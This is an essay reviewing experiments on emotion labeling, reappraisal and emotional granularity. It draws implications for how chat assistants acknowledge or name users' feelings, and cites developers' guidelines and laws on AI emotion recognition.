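A recent imaging study found the opposite of the 2007 result, at least to begin with. Lin, Jin and Jin (2026), in *Affect Labeling During Pictorial Encoding Enhances Their Recognition and Reduces Amygdalar Responses*, showed 37 people 240 pictures for one second each, half of them unpleasant and half neutral. Participants pressed a button to say whether the emotion was negative or neutral for a third of the pictures, said whether the picture contained a person for another third, and only viewed the rest.

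The left amygdala responded more strongly when participants judged the emotion than in the other two conditions, and the increase was larger for unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. Right afterwards, participants saw the pictures again, mixed with new ones, and indicated which they recognized. This time the left amygdala responded less to the unpleasant pictures whose emotion they had judged, about as little as to neutral pictures. Participants were also better at recognizing the pictures whose emotion they had judged.

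Lin and colleagues think timing explains the conflict with earlier work. In previous imaging studies, labeling had raised the amygdala's response, lowered it or left it unchanged. In their own earlier recordings of electrical activity in the brain, labeling strengthened the response to unpleasant pictures for the first three or four seconds and weakened it after that. Showing a picture for one second would mostly capture the increase, whereas the 2007 study showed each face for five seconds. The researchers predicted their result on this basis, which counts in favor of the explanation, but they didn't compare short and long viewing in the same experiment.

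The paper describes the study as preliminary. Sorting pictures into "negative" and "neutral" is also a very minimal form of labeling, because it doesn't require an emotion word. The second viewing immediately followed the first, so nobody knows whether the lower response would have lasted until the next day.

The amygdala activity in these results can't by itself show that labeling upsets people first and calms them later. Scanners measure brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. The amygdala also responds to pleasant pictures, and it is involved in attention and in picking out whatever seems important. A stronger response could mean that participants were more upset, or only that they were looking harder at the unpleasant part of the picture. If the response was weaker at the second viewing, they may have been calmer, or the familiar picture may no longer have stood out.

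The scans show that the brain responds differently to the same picture depending on the task, including in ways that people might not notice or report. They are more informative about feelings when researchers also collect ratings, as Burklund and colleagues did.

The main lesson for designers of assistants is that users asked how they feel ten seconds after a reply might answer differently if asked that evening. If the memory result carries over to conversation, users may also remember an episode better when the assistant has named their feeling, which they might not want if the episode was a minor embarrassment.

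### The case for leaving it unnamed

Even if labeling calms people a little, an assistant has good reasons not to name a feeling. It may guess wrong, and a wrong word might change what the user feels, as the first section described. Some experiments also suggest that naming a feeling makes it harder to reappraise afterwards, though Ariely and colleagues cite evidence that naming can help some people.

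Naming may also weaken good feelings. In the fourth of the 2011 studies, women enjoyed pleasant pictures slightly less when they chose a word for them. When a user writes "I got the job!", there is probably no reason to reduce their excitement, so "Congratulations! When do you start?" seems a better reply than an analysis of their pride and relief.

Users can also find it irritating when an assistant names their feelings. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to replace GPT-5.2 Instant, then the most-used model in ChatGPT. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the older model could seem "cringe" and come across as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Hall notes in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'* that such replies had become a source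 of memes.

OpenAI illustrated the change with a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 began its reply with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", though the user hadn't suggested that they were broken. That opening contains no emotion word, but it makes sense only if the user is worried that something is wrong with them. After several paragraphs about the city, the model added that none of its explanations meant the user was unlovable, which the user hadn't suggested either.

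GPT-5.3 began by saying that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, usually not because something is wrong with them. This new opening addresses the same supposed worry, but as a remark about people in general, so OpenAI's claim that this version "jumps straight into the answer" is only partly true. Further down, the model told the user that they might not be the problem, and that they tended to want authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth. It based this on how the user talks about relationships and also mentioned their coming move to New York, so it was presumably drawing on earlier conversations. Near the end, it reassured them again that this wasn't a personal failure.

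The new reply is less presumptuous, and a user who finds the general remark irrelevant can skip it more easily than a remark about themselves. But the example shows that it is hard to stop a model from presuming feelings by removing a few phrases, and that designers can't measure the problem by counting emotion words. "You're not a bad sister" implies that the user in the car feels guilty as clearly as the word "guilty" would. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how often either model presumes feelings.

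Saying nothing about a user's feelings also has drawbacks. Participants in the PAIR study valued it when the companion acknowledged their feelings before giving advice, and a list of job-hunting tips would be a poor response to someone who has spent the past hour in a parked car. But an assistant can acknowledge that something was hard without deciding which emotion it caused. Saying too little is also easier to correct than saying too much. A user who wanted to talk about the feeling can bring it up in the next message, but the assistant can't take back "you're jealous" once the user has read it.

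### What developers' rules and the law require

Developers' published guidelines for their models offer general principles that bear on this decision. OpenAI's Model Spec asks for a supportive and understanding space when users talk about their mental health. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to care about users' wellbeing without being paternalistic, to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to avoid unfounded assumptions about a user's age. The warning about assumptions could naturally extend to feelings, but these principles leave a lot to the model's judgment. Caring about the user in the car could be a reason to name the feeling, and avoiding paternalism could be a reason not to.

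The law also mostly leaves this choice to developers. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes, but it defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as face or voice. The ban therefore doesn't cover an assistant that relies only on what a user has written, though it may cover one that analyzes tone of voice.

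A 2025 Illinois law forbids licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. It has no exception for text, so it seems to cover a system that reads a client's messages. Because the law regulates therapy, it shouldn't normally prevent a general assistant from telling a user that something sounds disappointing. But it also restricts AI therapy itself, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to a company that presents its assistant as a therapist.

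### A short procedure

Since the benefit of naming is small and uncertain, it makes sense to leave a feeling unnamed unless there is a reason to name it. An assistant can check for a reason with three questions.

1. **Has the user mentioned a feeling?** If they write "I'm dreading Monday, what should I bring?", the assistant can acknowledge the dread briefly, in the user's own word. It doesn't need to upgrade it to "anxiety" or mention it again in every reply.
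2. **Does the answer depend on the feeling?** Someone who asks for the train times to their sister's town needs the times, whatever they feel about the visit. Someone who asks "Should I tell her I'm upset?" needs advice that depends on what "upset" means here, so the assistant has a reason to find out.
3. **Would naming it delay what they asked for?** If the user has ten minutes to finish a congratulations card, the assistant should write the card first. It can return to the feeling afterwards if the user seems to want that.

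Possible danger overrides the third question. If a user describes a breakup and then asks how many sleeping pills are safe to take, the assistant should ask directly whether they are thinking of harming themselves, even though this delays the answer.

The user in the car hasn't mentioned a feeling or asked for anything, so the assistant doesn't need to name the emotion yet. It can respond to what happened: "You'd applied for it too, and you still congratulated her." If the user then writes "I don't even know why I'm this upset", the conversation is now about the feeling, and helping them find a word for it is part of the answer.

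## Naming a feeling before trying to change it

After naming a feeling, an assistant often immediately offers a new way of seeing the situation. To someone nervous about a job interview, it might write, "It sounds like you're anxious. But they wouldn't have invited you if they didn't like your application." The first sentence offers a label for the feeling, and the second attempts reappraisal.

When psychologists tested whether naming a feeling helps someone reappraise it a few seconds later, naming mostly made reappraisal less effective. Yet friends and therapists often encourage people to say what they feel before they try to do anything about it. The two skills do seem to go together, since people with alexithymia, a lasting difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, use reappraisal less often than other people. But this correlation between habits doesn't show that naming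 a particular feeling helps someone to reappraise it.

### The first experiments

Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021), in *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies*, used photographs to test what happens when people name an emotion before trying to change it. In their first study, 80 people rated how negative and how positive each of 24 unpleasant pictures made them feel, from 1 to 7. They then saw each picture again for 12 seconds, in one of four groups. One group just looked. Another said aloud the strongest emotion they felt. A third reappraised, silently making up a story about the picture that made them feel better about it. The last group named the emotion and then made up a story.

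The researchers combined the two ratings into one score for unpleasant feeling and measured how it changed from the first viewing to the second. It fell by 1.66 points in the group that only reappraised and by 0.63 in the group that named their feelings first. The gap between the two averages was 1.21 times the typical spread of scores within a group (Cohen's d = 1.21), and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Naming without reappraisal made almost no difference.

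The obvious objection is that people who named first had less time to reappraise, because they had to fit both tasks into the same 12 seconds. The instructions made this worse. They told anyone who was struggling to find a word to keep trying until the picture disappeared, so some people may have had no time left for a story. (A programming error also cut the later pictures to about 10 seconds, but the result held when the researchers used only the earlier ones.)

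The combined score also hides a difference between the negative and positive ratings, which the *Supplementary Online Materials* analyze separately. People who only looked felt 0.33 points less negative at the second viewing, but also slightly less positive, so the two changes nearly canceled out. In people who named their emotions, the negative feeling didn't fade at all. Naming reduced the improvement in negative ratings by 0.99 points among people who reappraised and by 0.35 among people who only looked, and the difference between these two effects narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .058). The positive ratings gave clearer evidence that naming interferes with reappraisal in particular, but part of the effect may simply be that naming keeps a bad feeling from fading.

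The second study gave people the same amount of time to try to feel better, whether or not they had named their emotion first. Sixty people saw each picture for two periods of six seconds. In the first period they either looked or named their emotion, and in the second they either looked or tried to feel better. About half of them tried to feel better by reappraising. The others used mindful acceptance, which meant acknowledging whatever they felt, reminding themselves that it was only an emotion and would soon pass, and letting it go.

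In the second study, naming first still made both strategies less effective, but only by about a quarter of a point, compared with a full point in the first. Calculated from the reported averages, the loss was about a third of the benefit of reappraisal, compared with about 60% in the first study. The studies also differed in other ways, since each person in the second followed all the instructions in turn and had half as long to reappraise. Still, if lost time caused part of the first result, we would expect a smaller effect in the second.

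More surprisingly, people who named their emotion before trying to accept it felt worse than people who went straight to acceptance. Acceptance begins with acknowledging what one feels, so naming should have been a good first step. In this group, naming also tended to make people feel slightly worse when they did nothing afterwards.

### The replications

Ariely and colleagues repeated the first study twice online, after publicly registering their plans. They analyzed results from 111 people in the first replication and 115 in the second. The table shows the change in unpleasant feeling from the first viewing to the second in all three studies with this design.

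| Study | Looking | Naming | Reappraisal | Naming, then reappraisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nook and colleagues, study 1 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −1.66 | −0.63 |
| Ariely and colleagues, study 1 | +0.07 | +0.19 | −1.32 | −0.10 |
| Ariely and colleagues, study 2 | +0.06 | +0.19 | −0.68 | +0.07 |

Naming an emotion first again made reappraisal much less effective, with effect sizes of 1.32 and 0.86. In both replications, people who did so got no measurable benefit from reappraisal. The second estimate is imprecise, however, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 (a small effect) to 1.5 (a very large one).

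For pictures like these, there is good evidence that naming a feeling makes reappraisal less effective, but only weak evidence that naming does harm by itself. The paper also concludes that naming alone made people feel worse, because unpleasant feeling rose significantly in the naming groups. But it also rose a little in the groups that only looked at the pictures, and the difference between naming and looking wasn't significant in either replication.

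These replications don't settle the question of time, because they again used a single 12-second period for both tasks. Participants also typed their emotions instead of saying them, which probably took longer. Ariely and colleagues suggest typing may also matter because seeing a feeling written down could strengthen it. If so, this is relevant to chatbots, where most labels appear on a screen.

The researchers also excluded 79 of the 190 people they recruited for the first replication and 47 of the 162 for the second. Many had dropped out or missed a session. But independent judges also removed people whose stories didn't amount to reappraisal and people who too often typed something other than an emotion. People who only looked did neither task, so they couldn't be removed for these reasons. In the second replication, the exclusions left 35 people in the looking group and 35 in the naming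 group, but only 21 who reappraised and 24 who did both.

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, and uneven exclusions can undo this. The damage to the main comparison is probably limited, because both groups had to pass the check on their stories. In the second replication, the judges also removed people who had guessed the study's purpose, which makes it less likely that participants were reporting what they thought the researchers wanted.

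A further replication, Wolfe and Isaacowitz's *Effect of Emotion Naming on Emotion Regulation in Younger and Older Adults* (2023), did separate the two tasks. Fifty people aged 18 to 25 and 50 aged 60 or over viewed 80 pictures. They first either looked or named their emotion, then either looked or tried to change it. The researchers expected naming to hinder emotion regulation only in the younger group. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies*, lists a 2023 study by Bhalla with nearly the same title as Wolfe and Isaacowitz's, in which naming hindered both groups, the older one more. The two may well describe the same data, so counting them as one replication is safer.

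Ariely and colleagues also showed participants the same pictures again one to two days later. They had predicted that naming would help over time, as exposure to a feared object does, but they found no significant differences between the groups. The earlier benefit of reappraisal had also disappeared. The researchers note that the instructions were the same at both viewings, which may have encouraged people to respond as they had the first time.

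Nobody asked the participants to reappraise again in that last session, so the session doesn't show whether a named feeling is still harder to change a day later. If an assistant calls the user in the car jealous at lunchtime, we can't tell from these studies whether that will make a friend's sensible remark less helpful that evening.

### Why naming might get in the way

Nook and colleagues suggest crystallization as one explanation. To settle on the word "disgusted", a person has to dwell on what makes the picture disgusting, which may entrench that interpretation. The person may then find it harder to see the wound as stage makeup. Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory suggest a similar reason why reappraisal works best early: once someone has interpreted a situation one way, a new interpretation has to compete with the first.

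Crystallization would explain why the negative feeling didn't fade in people who named it. It explains the result for acceptance less well, because acceptance doesn't require a new interpretation of the picture. Explaining that result requires assuming that a named emotion is also harder to let go of. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis broader and harder to test.

Another possibility is that finding a word takes effort and leaves people less willing to make a further effort. Some participants do seem to have found naming hard. In the second study by Nook and colleagues, 11 of the 71 people who finished failed to give a usable emotion word on more than a third of the trials in at least one naming condition. Effort would also explain why naming hindered two such different strategies. These experiments compared naming only with just looking at the picture, so any mildly demanding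 task, such as counting the objects in it, might have had the same effect.

Lost time can't easily explain the results, because each task had its own six seconds. But it isn't quite ruled out, because people who were only looking had nothing else to do, and some may have started thinking of a story in case the next instruction called for one.

Zhu's account of labels as predictions, part of a theory called predictive processing, suggests a further explanation. When people aren't sure which emotion word fits, they have to compare several candidates with what they feel, which draws their attention to the feeling. Zhu was explaining what naming does by itself, but the idea extends to reappraisal. Someone trying to see a situation differently needs to think about the situation, but searching for a word has just turned their attention to how bad they feel. If this is right, a word that comes to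 mind at once should do less harm than one that takes ten seconds to find. Nook and colleagues recorded what participants said, so the delay before each word might provide a test.

These explanations have different implications for an assistant. A user can think about a reply for as long as they like, so lost time would hardly matter. If the problem is effort, an offered label should be nearly harmless, because reading the word "jealous" takes almost none. Asking the user to find a word just before a reframe would then be the mistake. Crystallization is more worrying, because an offered label could fix an interpretation just as the user's own word could, and a wrong label could fix one the user didn't have before. On Zhu's account, the harm would depend on how much doubt the label creates.

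### An experiment with the opposite result

One earlier experiment compared healthy people with people who had borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves intense and unstable emotions. It found that naming a feeling helped, but later papers disagree about which group benefited. According to Nook and colleagues, naming made later attempts to feel better more effective only in the healthy group, while Ariely and colleagues say it helped only the group with the disorder.

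The 2021 description matches the original abstract. In *Use your words*, Fitzpatrick, Ip and colleagues (2019) had participants listen to emotional stories and then type either the emotions they felt or the objects they could imagine seeing in the story. Participants then used reappraisal or mindfulness to reduce their emotion. Healthy participants reported less negative emotion with both strategies if they had typed emotions first. Participants with the disorder didn't report this benefit, but their heart rate varied more with their breathing while they typed emotions, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower bodily distress.

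The mistake in the 2026 paper makes the conflict between the experiments look smaller than it is, though it doesn't affect the paper's own results. Naming helped the healthy group, who more closely resemble the people in the picture studies, so designers can't treat the finding as a special case limited to people with a serious disorder.

The difference may come from the comparison task. In the picture studies, people who didn't name an emotion had nothing to do. In this study, everyone typed something, so both conditions probably took similar time and effort. Naming did better, as one might expect if effort or lost time had caused much of the trouble in the other experiments. But imagining the objects in an upsetting story may make the story more vivid and prolong the emotion, so naming may have looked helpful only because the comparison task made people feel worse.

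The stimuli differed as well. A story takes time to unfold and can leave a listener with mixed feelings, so there may be more for a name to clarify than with a photograph of a snake. But Nook and colleagues note that the experiment used only one trial per condition, while their own second study used 20. I would give the picture studies more weight for pictures. However, a story is closer to what users tell an assistant, so this result is a good reason not to assume that the picture studies apply to those conversations.

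### Timing and intensity

If naming gets in the way of reappraisal, an assistant could try leaving a gap between the two, but there is very little evidence on how long it should be. Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory found that a ten-second delay made no difference, which they say calls into question the usual advice to count to ten before speaking. But their participants didn't reappraise afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how long to wait before reappraising. Ten seconds is also short compared with many delays in ordinary life. As the researchers point out, people may name what they felt during an argument only hours later. Ariely and colleagues propose a more informative experiment, in which people would reappraise a full day after naming.

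The opposite effects that Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory found for intense and milder pictures may help explain why naming alone did so little in the experiments on reappraisal. All these studies drew on a standard set of photographs that other people had rated for pleasantness from 1 to 9. The intense pictures averaged 1.99 and the milder ones 3.34. The pictures in the first study by Nook and colleagues ranged from 1.6 to 3.95 and averaged 2.68, about halfway between those two averages. If naming reduced distress at the worst pictures and increased it at the mildest, the two effects could have canceled out. This is a guess, but the researchers have published their data, so others could check it.

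Inaccurate labels apparently didn't cause the extra distress from milder pictures. Participants rated how well their chosen label described their feeling at an average of 4.72 out of 5, with no significant difference between mild and intense pictures. Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory suggest that a strong emotion word brings related negative feelings to mind. Someone looking at a horrifying picture already has those feelings, but someone looking at a mildly unpleasant one may not. So even an accurate label from an assistant may add to a user's distress.

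### Two replies to the user in the car

Suppose the user has just written, "I don't even know why I'm this upset." An assistant that wants to offer another way of seeing the situation could do it with or without a label:

- **Name, then reframe:** "It sounds like you're jealous of your sister. But there was only one job, and missing out on it doesn't mean you're not good at what you do."
- **Reframe without naming:** "That's hard news to hear from your sister. There was only one job, though, and missing out on it doesn't mean you're not good at what you do."

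The picture studies support the second reply, but their participants did the naming and reappraising themselves, whereas the user here only has to read the reply. Reappraisal with someone else's help may work differently. Ariely and colleagues cite a study in which people still felt better 24 hours later if peers had helped them reappraise, but not if they had reappraised alone.

The photographs also showed strangers, so participants could make up any story they liked, but the user can't decide that the sister didn't get the job. A reframe about someone's own life has to be true, or at least believable, and this probably matters more than whether an emotion word comes before it. "They must have found it hard to choose between you" might be comforting, but the assistant doesn't know whether it is true.

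Nook and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. They say naming may still help when people regulate their feelings over a long period, express them to somebody else, or make sense of a complicated experience in their own life. At least the last two apply to the user in the car.

The second reply has another advantage that doesn't depend on the experiments. In the first reply, the label and the reframe don't match. A jealous user minds that their sister has the job, and reassurance about their own ability doesn't address that. If the user is disappointed or ashamed instead, the reassurance may help, but they first have to set aside a label that doesn't fit. Without the label, the reframe can work for a user who feels any of these things.

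I think the evidence is strong enough that an assistant about to offer a new perspective should not name the feeling unless it has another reason to. The benefit may be small, since naming made results only about a quarter of a point worse on a seven-point scale when people had equal time, but leaving out a word does little harm. The evidence is much too weak to justify withholding a word from someone who wants one. This user may well want one, in which case the assistant can offer the new perspective later.

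The user has also already named the feeling, though only vaguely, by the standard Nook and colleagues used. Participants in their studies answered "upset" 57 times, and the researchers counted it as an emotion word. The assistant can work with "upset" for now, and doesn't have to replace it with "jealous" just before asking the user to see things differently.

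## Choosing how specific the word should be

The user in the car has said "upset", which could mean disappointed, ashamed, resentful or several other things. An assistant that helps them find a word has to decide how specific it should be. Popular advice is to be as specific as possible. Vine, Boyd and Pennebaker (2020), in *Natural emotion vocabularies as windows on distress and well-being*, note that self-styled experts publish long lists of emotion words and that readers are urged to learn as many as they can.

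The argument for specific words is that they help people decide what to do. Erbas, Gendron and Fugate (2022), in *The role of emotional granularity in emotional regulation, mental disorders, and well-being*, compare someone who feels bad after talking to a friend, without knowing why, with someone who feels guilty. The guilty person can call the friend and apologize. Similarly, if the user in the car realizes that they resent their sister for applying without telling them, they can raise it with her. The word "upset" wouldn't have suggested doing that.

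Most of the evidence for this argument comes from research on emotional granularity. People who make finer distinctions between their feelings tend to be somewhat better off. But the standard measure of granularity ignores which words people use when they talk, so the research is weaker evidence for replacing "bad" with "resentful" than it first appears.

### How researchers measure granularity

Researchers usually prompt people several times a day for a week or more to rate how strongly they feel each emotion on a fixed list. The researchers then check whether the ratings of unpleasant emotions rise and fall together, and do the same for pleasant ones. If someone's sadness, anger and anxiety always go up and down together, that person probably isn't distinguishing much between them.

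Suppose Ana and Ben each rate three emotions from 0 to 6 on three days:

| Day | Ana: sad | Ana: angry | Ana: anxious | Ben: sad | Ben: angry | Ben: anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Friday | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ana and Ben both have an average rating of 3, so they felt equally bad over the week. But Ana had a terrible Monday, a middling Wednesday and a good Friday on every emotion, while Ben was mainly sad on Monday, angry on Wednesday and anxious on Friday.

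The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses this difference as a number. One common version is:

ICC = (variation between days − leftover variation) ÷ variation between days

To get the variation between days, we average each day's three ratings, take the variance of those averages and multiply it by three, the number of emotions. Ana's daily averages are 5, 3 and 1, with a variance of 4, so her result is 12. Ben's are 3, 4 and 2, with a variance of 1, so his result is 3.

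The leftover variation shows how far the emotions depart from the day's average. Ana's ratings on Monday differ from that day's average by 0, −1 and 1. Squaring all nine of her differences and adding them up gives 4, and Ben's add up to 10. We then divide by 4, which is the number of days minus one times the number of emotions minus one. This gives 1 for Ana and 2.5 for Ben. (If one emotion had a higher average than the others over the week, we would subtract that difference first, but here each emotion averages 3.)

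Ana's ICC is therefore (12 − 1) ÷ 12, or .92, and Ben's is (3 − 2.5) ÷ 3, or .17. A high ICC means low granularity, which is why researchers usually reverse the score so that higher numbers mean finer distinctions.

The formula can also give negative values. If Ben had rated his sadness on Wednesday as 1 instead of 3, he would have separated it more sharply from his anger, and his ICC would have fallen to −1.73. A correlation can't normally be below −1, and researchers disagree about how to handle negative ICCs. Hoemann, Barrett and Quigley (2021), in *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment*, calculated an ICC for each day and excluded the negative ones. Thompson, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Emotion Differentiation in Current and Remitted Major Depressive Disorder*, changed the negative values of 14 of their 215 participants to zero, which counts as high granularity.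 They reasoned that these participants' ratings otherwise resembled those of people with low positive values. Their approach seems better for cases like Ben's, since excluding him would remove someone who distinguishes his emotions unusually well.

A low ICC isn't always a sign of insight, though. Someone who picks numbers at random will also produce uncorrelated ratings, and people can score well by reporting only one emotion at a time. Erik Nook's review *Emotion Differentiation and Youth Mental Health* (2021) describes a study of 143 people aged 5 to 25 in which granularity for negative emotions fell from childhood to about age 15 and then rose again. Young children showed higher granularity than teenagers because they more often reported a single emotion, which probably doesn't mean they understood mixed feelings better.

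### Granularity and the words people use

The researchers also supply the list of words, so participants don't choose their own. Yet people often describe granularity as a way of talking. A University of Rochester article about research led by the psychologist Lisa Starr says that teenagers who use terms such as "annoyed" or "ashamed", instead of just "bad", are better protected against depression after stressful events. Starr's team measured granularity from repeated ratings, so this description assumes that people whose ratings are more differentiated also speak more precisely.

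Thompson and colleagues tested this assumption. Their participants rated their emotions five times a day for two weeks, and also described how they felt at one moment, in as much detail as they needed. The researchers noted whether each description contained emotion words, such as "sad", or general words, such as "bad" or "fine". Neither kind of word was related to granularity, with all correlations between −.13 and .09.

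This isn't a strong test, because each participant wrote only one description and hardly anyone used a vague negative word. Even among people who were currently depressed, only about 2% did, while 66% used a negative emotion word. If adults seldom stop at "bad" when asked to describe their feelings in writing, an assistant will need to help them find a more specific word less often than the popular advice suggests. But people may be vaguer in a passing remark to a chatbot.

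### What granularity predicts

The influential 2015 review *Unpacking Emotion Differentiation*, by the psychologists Todd Kashdan, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Patrick McKnight, argued that people who make finer distinctions between their negative emotions cope better with intense distress. These people were less likely to drink heavily, behave aggressively or injure themselves, and had less severe anxiety and depression. Hoemann and colleagues add later findings, including fewer urges to binge eat and fewer relapses into drug use. The results are more consistent for negative emotions than for positive ones.

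The average effects are small. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Association Between Complexity of Emotion* (O'Toole, Renna and colleagues, 2019) covered 27 studies of how people with more complex emotional experience respond to situations. Most of the studies measured granularity, and the correlations with adaptive responses ranged from .06 to .15. A 2022 meta-analysis by Seah and Coifman found a correlation of −.15 between granularity for negative emotions and harmful behaviors such as binge drinking, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people in these behaviors.

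Thompson and colleagues compared emotional granularity in 48 people with current depression, 80 who had recovered from at least two episodes, and 87 who had never had a mood or anxiety disorder. The depressed and recovered groups had about the same granularity, and both had less than the healthy group. So low granularity may be a lasting trait that makes people vulnerable to depression, or an effect of depression that persists after recovery. *Changes in emotional granularity* (2026) followed adolescents during a population-wide stressful event and found that granularity predicted later social anxiety better than it predicted depression.

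All of this evidence is correlational. Telling emotions apart may help people cope, but coping well may also make it easier to tell emotions apart. Hoemann and colleagues cite evidence that distress predicts lower granularity.

### Does granularity add anything to average mood?

The most serious challenge to this research is that granularity may mostly be an indirect measure of how bad people feel. *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information* (Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies in which 1,777 people had repeatedly rated their emotions in daily life. It calculated 16 measures from the ratings, including granularity, average positive and negative mood, and how much each kind of mood varied, then tested how well different sets of measures predicted differences between people in life satisfaction and in symptoms of depression and borderline personality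 disorder.

| Outcome | Average mood only | Average mood and variability | Best selection from all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Life satisfaction | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Borderline symptoms | 21% | 28% | 27% |

The percentages are the share of the differences that each model predicted in people whose data the researchers had held back. Extra measures that mainly add noise can therefore make the predictions slightly worse.

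Granularity for negative emotions predicted depressive symptoms by itself, but it added nothing significant once the researchers accounted for average mood. Thompson and colleagues also found that people with lower granularity had more depressive symptoms on one of two questionnaires (a correlation of −.23), but this link disappeared after they adjusted for the intensity of negative emotions. How researchers handle negative ICCs doesn't seem to explain the result, since Dejonckheere and colleagues reached the same conclusions with and without the 79 negative cases.

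Demiralp and colleagues (2012), however, found lower granularity in people with depression even after allowing for intensity. In a reply to the 2019 paper, Lapate and Heller argue that researchers should measure emotions after meaningful events instead of at random moments. They point out that depressed and non-depressed people can have similar baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol but differ in how quickly these levels recover after stress. This is a fair criticism of random prompts, but their evidence is about recovery, not granularity. They also agree that researchers should consider average levels first.

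*Negative affect instability predicts elevated depressive and generalized anxiety disorder symptoms* found that sharper swings in negative mood were linked to these symptoms even after accounting for how intense the mood was. It therefore seems premature to dismiss every measure of how emotions change, but this result, too, concerns a different measure.

Adjusting for mood can also hide a real benefit of granularity. Suppose Ben's ability to tell anger from anxiety helps him deal with both, so that over a year he feels less bad than Ana. A researcher who adjusted for mood would then remove the effect they were looking for. Telling this apart from granularity doing nothing would take an experiment that raised granularity and then followed people's moods, because correlations from a couple of weeks of ratings can't distinguish the two.

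### A large vocabulary is not the same thing

People who use many different words for unpleasant emotions seem to be slightly unhappier than others, though we might expect the opposite if specific words helped people feel better. Vine and colleagues asked 1,567 students to write down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes, then counted how many different emotion words each essay contained relative to its length, treating "sad" and "sadness" as one word. Students with a wider negative vocabulary tended to be more neurotic (a correlation of .17), have more depressive symptoms (.11) and rate their health as worse (−.13).

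An obvious explanation is that unhappy people write about unhappy things, so they use such words more often. When the researchers adjusted for the emotional tone of the essays and the writers' general vocabulary, the correlation with neuroticism fell to .08 and the one with depressive symptoms vanished. The paper emphasizes that many other relationships survived these adjustments, but the tone of the writing seems to have been enough to explain the link with depression.

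The students had also rated their moods before and after writing. Those who used a wider variety of words for sadness became sadder but not more worried, and those who used more words for anger became angrier. The correlations were small, at about .1, and the researchers warn that they don't show cause. Someone whose sadness is already growing may use more words to describe it. Still, the pattern doesn't suggest that using more words for a feeling makes it go away.

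The researchers found similar patterns in more than 35,000 blogs. They had no questionnaires from the bloggers, so they inferred wellbeing from other features of the writing, such as frequent use of "I" and of words about illness. This makes the blogs weaker evidence than a sample this large would usually provide.

DeLap and colleagues (2025) measured vocabulary and granularity in the same 241 adolescents, aged 14 to 17. They took vocabulary from recorded interviews about stressful events and granularity from a week of ratings, and tested two competing predictions. One was that knowing more words might help people separate their emotions, so vocabulary and granularity should rise together. The other was that people who experience their emotions distinctly might need fewer words to describe them.

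The results favored the second prediction. Simply Psychology's *Emotion vocabulary, emotion differentiation, and depression among adolescents* reports a correlation of −.19 between negative vocabulary and granularity. A wider vocabulary and lower granularity were each linked to more depression, even when the researchers considered them together. But teenagers with more serious troubles had more to describe in an interview about stress, which could explain some of their extra words.

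Thinking of emotion words quickly doesn't seem to matter much either. Hegefeld, Satpute and colleagues (2023), in *Fluency Generating Emotion Words Correlates With Verbal Measures But Not Emotion Regulation*, asked 151 people to write down as many emotion words as they could in one minute, and they managed about 12 or 13. Those who wrote more also tended to write more words beginning with P (a correlation of .54), but they were no less depressed and no better at identifying their feelings or at reappraisal. Perhaps listing emotion words is too different from finding a word for a feeling while having it.

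These were the same participants as in the 2021 experiments by Nook and colleagues, in which naming an emotion made reappraisal less effective. If the effort of searching for a word had caused that interference, it should have been weaker in people who think of emotion words easily. Hegefeld and colleagues found no such relationship. The comparison included only 60 people, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the result counts somewhat against effort as the explanation.

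Offering one well-chosen emotion word is different from listing several. "It sounds like you're hurt, resentful, ashamed and maybe grieving" leaves the user with more to sort out than "disappointed" does. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who labeled an emotion with fewer words were more inclined to choose problem solving and reappraisal. Participants only said what they would do, so it isn't known whether they would have done it.

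### Can people learn to make finer distinctions?

Granularity seems to increase with practice. In the study by Hoemann and colleagues, 50 healthy adults answered roughly nine prompts a day for about 14 days. At each prompt they wrote down at least one word for how they felt. Each evening they described the same moments and rated 18 emotions for each. During the study, their granularity rose for both positive emotions (d = 0.50, a medium effect) and negative ones (d = 0.32, a smaller one). Widdershoven and colleagues (2019) had already reported increases in people with depression who rated their emotions over six weeks.

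The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. People who grow tired of rating 18 emotions may become careless, and careless ratings can look like fine distinctions. Many participants did tell the researchers they had become more aware of their emotions, though the researchers didn't collect these remarks systematically.

People who answered more prompts a day gained more granularity for positive emotions but less for negative ones, and some may have lost granularity for negative emotions. Those who wrote longer descriptions of events also tended to gain less for negative emotions. The proportion of emotional language in the descriptions made no detectable difference. Participants chose how many prompts to answer, so these patterns may reflect differences between the participants rather than an effect of the prompts. Still, they give designers little reason to have an assistant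 ask about feelings many times a day.

Teaching people about emotions may also increase their granularity. In *From Knowledge to Differentiation* (2021), Vedernikova, Kuppens and Erbas report that an intervention to increase people's knowledge of emotions raised their granularity for negative ones. This is better evidence that granularity can change than its correlations with vocabulary, because the study tested an intervention.

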